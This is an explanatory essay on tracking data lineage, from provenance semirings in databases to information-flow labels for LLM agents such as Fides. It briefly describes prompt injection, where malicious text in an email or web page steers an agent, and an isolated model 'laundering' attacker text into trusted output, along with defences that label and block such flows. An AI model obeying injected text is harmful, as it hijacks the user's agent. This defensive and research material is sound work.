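A database query combines rows by fixed rules, so the software can trace each result to the exact rows that went into it. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) showed how to record this with algebra. Each source row gets a variable. If a result needs two rows together, the software multiplies their variables. If a result can arise in more than one way, the software adds the expressions for each way.

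Suppose a database holds three facts about the battery additive:

- a: the laboratory's cell tester is accurate;
- b: a first trial on that tester found slower capacity loss;
- c: a second trial on the same tester found slower capacity loss.

The claim that the additive slows capacity loss follows from a and b, or from a and c, so its provenance is ab + ac.

A semiring is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow most rules of school arithmetic, without subtraction or division. The values don't have to be numbers, so the same formula can be used to answer several questions.

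| Question | Multiplication means | Addition means | Answer for ab + ac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the claim still follow without c? | And | Or | Yes, from a and b |
| How many derivations does it have? | Multiply | Add | 2 |
| Which sources contributed? | Merge the sets | Merge the sets | {a, b, c} |
| Under what conditions does it follow? | Both hold | At least one holds | a holds, and so does b or c |

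Green and colleagues proved that the usual rules for rearranging queries hold for annotated data exactly when the annotations form a commutative semiring, one in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. They also proved that filling in values after the query gives the same result as running the query on those values. The database can therefore compute the formula once, before anyone chooses which question to answer with it.

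The formula holds more information than a list of sources. A claim that needs all three facts has provenance abc but the same source list, {a, b, c}. If a journal retracts the first trial, b, the claim with provenance ab + ac still has support from ac, but the claim with provenance abc has none.

The formula also prevents double counting. Suppose the three facts are independent, with probabilities a = 0.9, b = 0.8 and c = 0.5. The first derivation then holds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the second with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A program that sees only these two numbers might treat the derivations as independent:

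1 − (1 − 0.72)(1 − 0.45) = 0.846.

But both derivations fail if the tester is inaccurate. The lineage shows that they share a, so the program should count it once:

0.9 × [1 − (1 − 0.8)(1 − 0.5)] = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The error is small here because the tester is probably accurate. If a, the probability that it is accurate, were only 0.5 and there were ten trials with a probability of 0.8 each, treating the derivations as independent would give 99.4%, while the right answer is about 50%. Even that is only the probability that at least one derivation holds. The probability that the additive works could be higher, because it might work even if the tester is broken.

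### Storing doubt and lineage together

Trio, a database system from Stanford, stored uncertainty and lineage with the data. Widom proposed it in *Trio*, and Benjelloun, Das Sarma and colleagues described its data model in *ULDBs* (2006). In Widom's example, a row records that student 123 is majoring in economics or computer science. If one query lists economics students and another lists computer science students, the student may appear in both results. The lineage shows that the two entries come from competing versions of the same row, so they can't both be right. Lineage also lets the database run the query first and calculate confidence afterwards, only for the results someone needs.

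These methods now work in ordinary databases. ProvSQL, a PostgreSQL extension documented in the extension directory PGXN, can return either the smallest sets of rows that support a result or the full formula. *TOKI* (2026) applies the same algebra to agent memory. When a new memory contradicts and replaces an old one, the software writes an audit entry from which it can recover the old fact.

*PAGR* (Wang and Wu, 2026) proposes a similar separation for retrieval. A fact is "base" if an admitted source supports it directly, "derived" if it follows from base facts by declared rules, and a "hypothesis" if it comes from a language model, a similarity score or any other process outside those rules. Only new evidence or a valid derivation can promote a hypothesis. Wang and Wu prove that replacing every learned component would not change the test for certifying a fact, but could change which certified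 facts a search finds.

The design is theoretical, and its guarantee of truth assumes that the sources are correct and the rules are valid. It also needs facts written as typed relations, which, like those in nanopublications, have no obvious place for a word like "may". If a model dropped that word while extracting a relation from text, the stronger claim could enter the database as a base fact, and every derivation from it would still be formally valid.

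### Labels that code combines

Unlike a database query, a summariser doesn't follow fixed rules, so the surrounding software can't tell which inputs a sentence came from. Information-flow control, a method from computer security, therefore treats every input as a possible source.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, an agent system built on this principle to stop malicious text in an email or web page from steering an agent. Each value has a label showing whether it is trusted and who may read it. When code combines values, the result gets the most restrictive label among them, so one untrusted input makes the result untrusted.

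Labels can also be sets of people. Suppose one document's possible authors are Ana and Ben, and another's are Ben and Cleo. A text based on both has all three as possible authors, which is a simple form of lineage. If the labels instead list permitted readers, only Ben may read the combined text.

Fides gives a model's reply the combined label of everything in the model's input. The model never writes the label, so it can't lose or change it. Wang and colleagues classify Fides and CaMeL, another system from 2025, as defences that track how untrusted data spreads.

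*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes a richer tag with three parts: the set of origins O, a trust level τ, and a set B of obligations, such as checks that nobody has yet carried out. Code merges two tags as follows:

merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩.

If an agent combines the pilot study (trust 3) with a forum post (trust 1), the result has both origins and a trust level of 1. Passing it through more agents can't remove an origin or raise the trust level. Only a separate certificate can raise it, and only for a particular use. *SPA* (2026) uses a similar rule for the output of an isolated model, so that the model can't "launder" an attacker's text into something the system trusts more.

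This rule prevents one kind of laundering. But the label, like a derivation link in PROV, is the same whether the summariser writes "may slow" or "slows". A designer could have the code reset a claim's support status to "unverified" whenever its wording changes, but then every harmless edit would need a new check.

Like the risk formula in PropUQ-MAS, the merge rule doesn't account for corroboration. If two independent trials agree, their combined trust level is still the lower of the two. In semiring terms, the rule combines all inputs as if the model had used them jointly. Combining them by addition, as alternatives, would require information that either trial was enough on its own, which the code doesn't have.

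### Passing a pointer instead of the text

Once an agent has read an untrusted email, everything it writes has an untrusted label, and a security policy may block its next action. Fides avoids some of this by hiding untrusted results from the model. It stores an email in memory and shows the model only a name, such as `#read_emails_0`. If the user wants to forward the email, the model passes the name to the messaging tool, and code replaces the name with the stored text. The email arrives word for word with its own label, although the model that planned the steps never read it.

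This doesn't work if the user wants a summary. In that case, a second model, which has no tools, reads the stored email, and code puts its answer in a new variable with the combined label. The planning model can also read a variable directly, but its context then takes on that variable's label.

Costa and colleagues measured how label checks affected the number of tasks GPT-4o completed, using 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody attacked the agent. In the rows with checks, code blocked any tool call that the labels did not permit.

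| Design | Checks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads everything | No | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Model reads everything | Yes | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Pointers only | Yes | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% |
| Fides | No | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| Fides | Yes | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Across the four settings, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while Fides completed 50% with checks. Many of Fides's failures were intended, since some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. In other failures, GPT-4o mixed up variable names or called an unnecessary tool. The stronger model o1 raised Fides's success on travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so part of the drop in completed tasks comes from GPT-4o's difficulty with pointers.

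A chain that only writes reports has few actions to block, so it could carry the same labels with less disruption. Pointers could also preserve the word "may" in the battery chain. The summariser would select the study's sentence by its identifier, and code would insert the original wording into the report. Hirsch and colleagues' test of verbatim snippets suggests a modest benefit. However, an agent comparing three studies must read them and write its own sentence, and a pointer can't preserve wording that the agent has replaced.

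### Labels that spread to everything

Suppose an orchestrator reads summaries from five subagents, each based on twelve sources. Code has to label every sentence of the final report with all sixty sources. The list is complete, but it doesn't help the engineer find the pilot study behind the sentence about the additive. Security researchers call this "label creep". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case "label explosion", where every piece of data has the label "everything".

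Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced Fides as an experimental feature of the company's Agent Framework, acknowledges that one untrusted item makes the rest of a run untrusted unless someone explicitly removes it. The release also has the opposite weakness. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats its results as trusted, so missing information makes a claim look better supported.

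Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how much label creep could be reduced by better system design. The main simulations used 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, usually divided among five agents, and ran no language models. Some calls introduced a "sensitive" label, and any agent that received labelled information kept the label from then on. The researchers measured the share of calls that either introduced the label or ran while the agent already carried it.

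Each network was compared with an ideal one that linked only the agents that needed each other's results. With four sensitive calls per task, the share of calls that were labelled was about 5 percentage points higher in a star, where messages pass through a central orchestrator, than in the ideal network. It was 4 points higher in a hierarchy and 3 points higher in a ring. A mesh, where every agent can contact every other, matched the ideal. Research agents often work in a star, so letting subagents send notes directly to the agents that need them might keep labels more specific.

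Giving all the sensitive tools to the same few agents also helped, as did using more agents, because each one saw less of the task. But the number of links to monitor grows from 10 in a mesh of 5 agents to 190 in a mesh of 20. Labels still spread in the ideal network because some steps really did depend on sensitive results. Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone can't solve the problem and that systems need a safe way to remove labels. Their tasks were random and their labels had only two levels, so the exact percentages may not apply to chains that track individual sources.

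Checks based on content can also block legitimate work. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that registers where data came from and decides, without using a language model, whether an agent may use it. The software blocked at least one action in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios. The paper lists transformed content as one of the software's limits, and a summariser transforms nearly everything it reads.

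### Working out which inputs mattered

Models are unreliable at naming the sources they used, so asking them is not a dependable way to shorten the list. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, asked three models to name the sentences behind an answer, using five datasets with 500 questions each. Those sentences alone were enough to produce the same answer in 65% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash.

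The BLIP system runs the model again on parts of the text to find a set of sentences that gives an equivalent answer, where removing any one sentence would change that answer. One use is a project in which journalists extract officers' names from more than 3,500 police files. A reporter could check a few sentences instead of a 35-page document.

Removing one sentence at a time would take over two hours for a typical research paper and cost more than 100 times as much as answering the original question. BLIP starts with the passages most likely to matter and reduces the cost to about that of answering the original question. It can also find several sufficient sets, which correspond roughly to the alternatives in ab + ac.

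BLIP is designed so that the sentences it selects always reproduce the answer. But another model often has to judge whether two answers are equivalent, and in a separate test such judges were right about 94% of the time. Reproducing an answer also doesn't make it correct. If the model learned the answer in training, it might give the same answer from an unrelated sentence or no text at all.

Rerunning the model can also justify a shorter label. Costa and colleagues describe earlier work that estimates which messages influenced a reply, then generates a new reply from only those messages. The code can leave the other sources off the label because the model never saw them when it wrote the new reply. If the estimate was poor, the reply may be worse, but its list of sources is still accurate. The selection can also introduce bias. For example, if it left out a trial that found no effect, the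 result would be a confident summary, even though its label was accurate.

In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid reruns by examining the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. They prove that a small change to an input can affect the output only through attention. But an input that receives very little attention can still determine the output, so Sightline uses a classifier, trained on examples, to identify which inputs the model used. The classifier's threshold is set on further examples so that, on average, it misses no more than a chosen share of the inputs the model used.

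The tests used four small open models and prompts from open-source programs that were not in Sightline's training data. With a target of missing 1% of the inputs that mattered, Sightline removed between 44% and 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. The best alternative for each model removed between 22% and 38%. In a test with an agent and a target of missing 5%, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of the necessary ones per episode.

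With these results, most lists would be only slightly shorter. In the main test, 12% to 14% of the inputs were unnecessary, so removing about half of them cuts the full list by 5% to 9%. Most labels were there because the output reflected the input. Sightline also works only on whole inputs and outputs, so it can show that the pilot study contributed to a summary, but not which sentence it contributed to.

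Missed sources also add up along a chain, as uncorrected errors do. If each hand-off misses 1% of the sources that mattered, such a source has a 90% chance of surviving ten hand-offs. If each misses 5%, the chance falls to 60%. The guarantee assumes that new prompts resemble those used to set the threshold. Three language models determined which inputs counted as used, and another filled the prompts with plausible values because the researchers could not record real ones at scale.

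Sightline is fast, taking less than a quarter of a second per call, and it doesn't need access to the model that wrote the text. When one of the four models read another's prompts and outputs, it was about as accurate as the other model was when reading its own.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes replacing yes-or-no labels with graded ones that estimate how much information each input contributed. Graded labels could put the pilot study near the top of a list of sixty sources. But a source can matter a great deal even if it contributes very little text, such as the word "may".

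### Fields that a model cannot leave empty

Software can also require a source for every claim. With constrained decoding, the program running a model blocks any token that would break a required format. A developer could define a claim as a piece of text plus a `source` field, and allow only the identifiers of documents that the chain has retrieved. The model then can't leave the field empty or invent a document. It can still pick the wrong one, and if it has no source for a claim, it may have to cite a document that doesn't support it. The format should therefore include an option such as "none".

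*Agent-Sentry* (2026) checks such identifiers after the fact. Each value an agent passes to a tool has a list of source identifiers. If an identifier matches neither the user's request nor an earlier tool call, the software marks the source "unknown" and treats it as hostile. This is safer than Microsoft's default of treating unlabelled tools as trusted.

Code can also use this record to count how many untrusted steps in a row led to a value. If an agent finds a link on an untrusted forum and copies a number from the untrusted page it leads to, the count is two. The count resembles the distinction between second-hand and third-hand reports in the Mamaindê language, except that code calculates it from the record.

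Restricting the format of an answer can also limit how much a model can distort. Costa and colleagues include the type of an answer in its label, because a yes-or-no answer can carry far less information than free text. An orchestrator could ask an isolated model whether the battery study tested more than 100 cells and accept only "yes" or "no". The answer might be wrong, but it couldn't add an unsupported sentence about capacity loss. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because most of the AgentDojo tasks didn't need it.

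### What a signature adds

Signatures and fingerprints like those in C2PA can also reveal edits to a log. If the software signs each entry and includes a fingerprint of the previous one, an early entry that is changed will no longer match its signature or the fingerprint in the next entry.

Wang and colleagues treat protecting a record against changes as separate from how the record was produced. A list of sources written by a model and a list compiled by code from a log can both have valid signatures, but a signature doesn't make the model's list more accurate.

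Signatures could still help code decide how restrictive a label should be. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation, or a code change from an authenticated maintainer, might justify a narrower label. That is reasonable if the signer has earned trust, but someone has to decide which signers to trust.

A signature on the summariser's sentence wouldn't reveal the missing "may". But once the engineer discovers the error, she can use the signature to prove which program produced the sentence and search for other claims that program signed.
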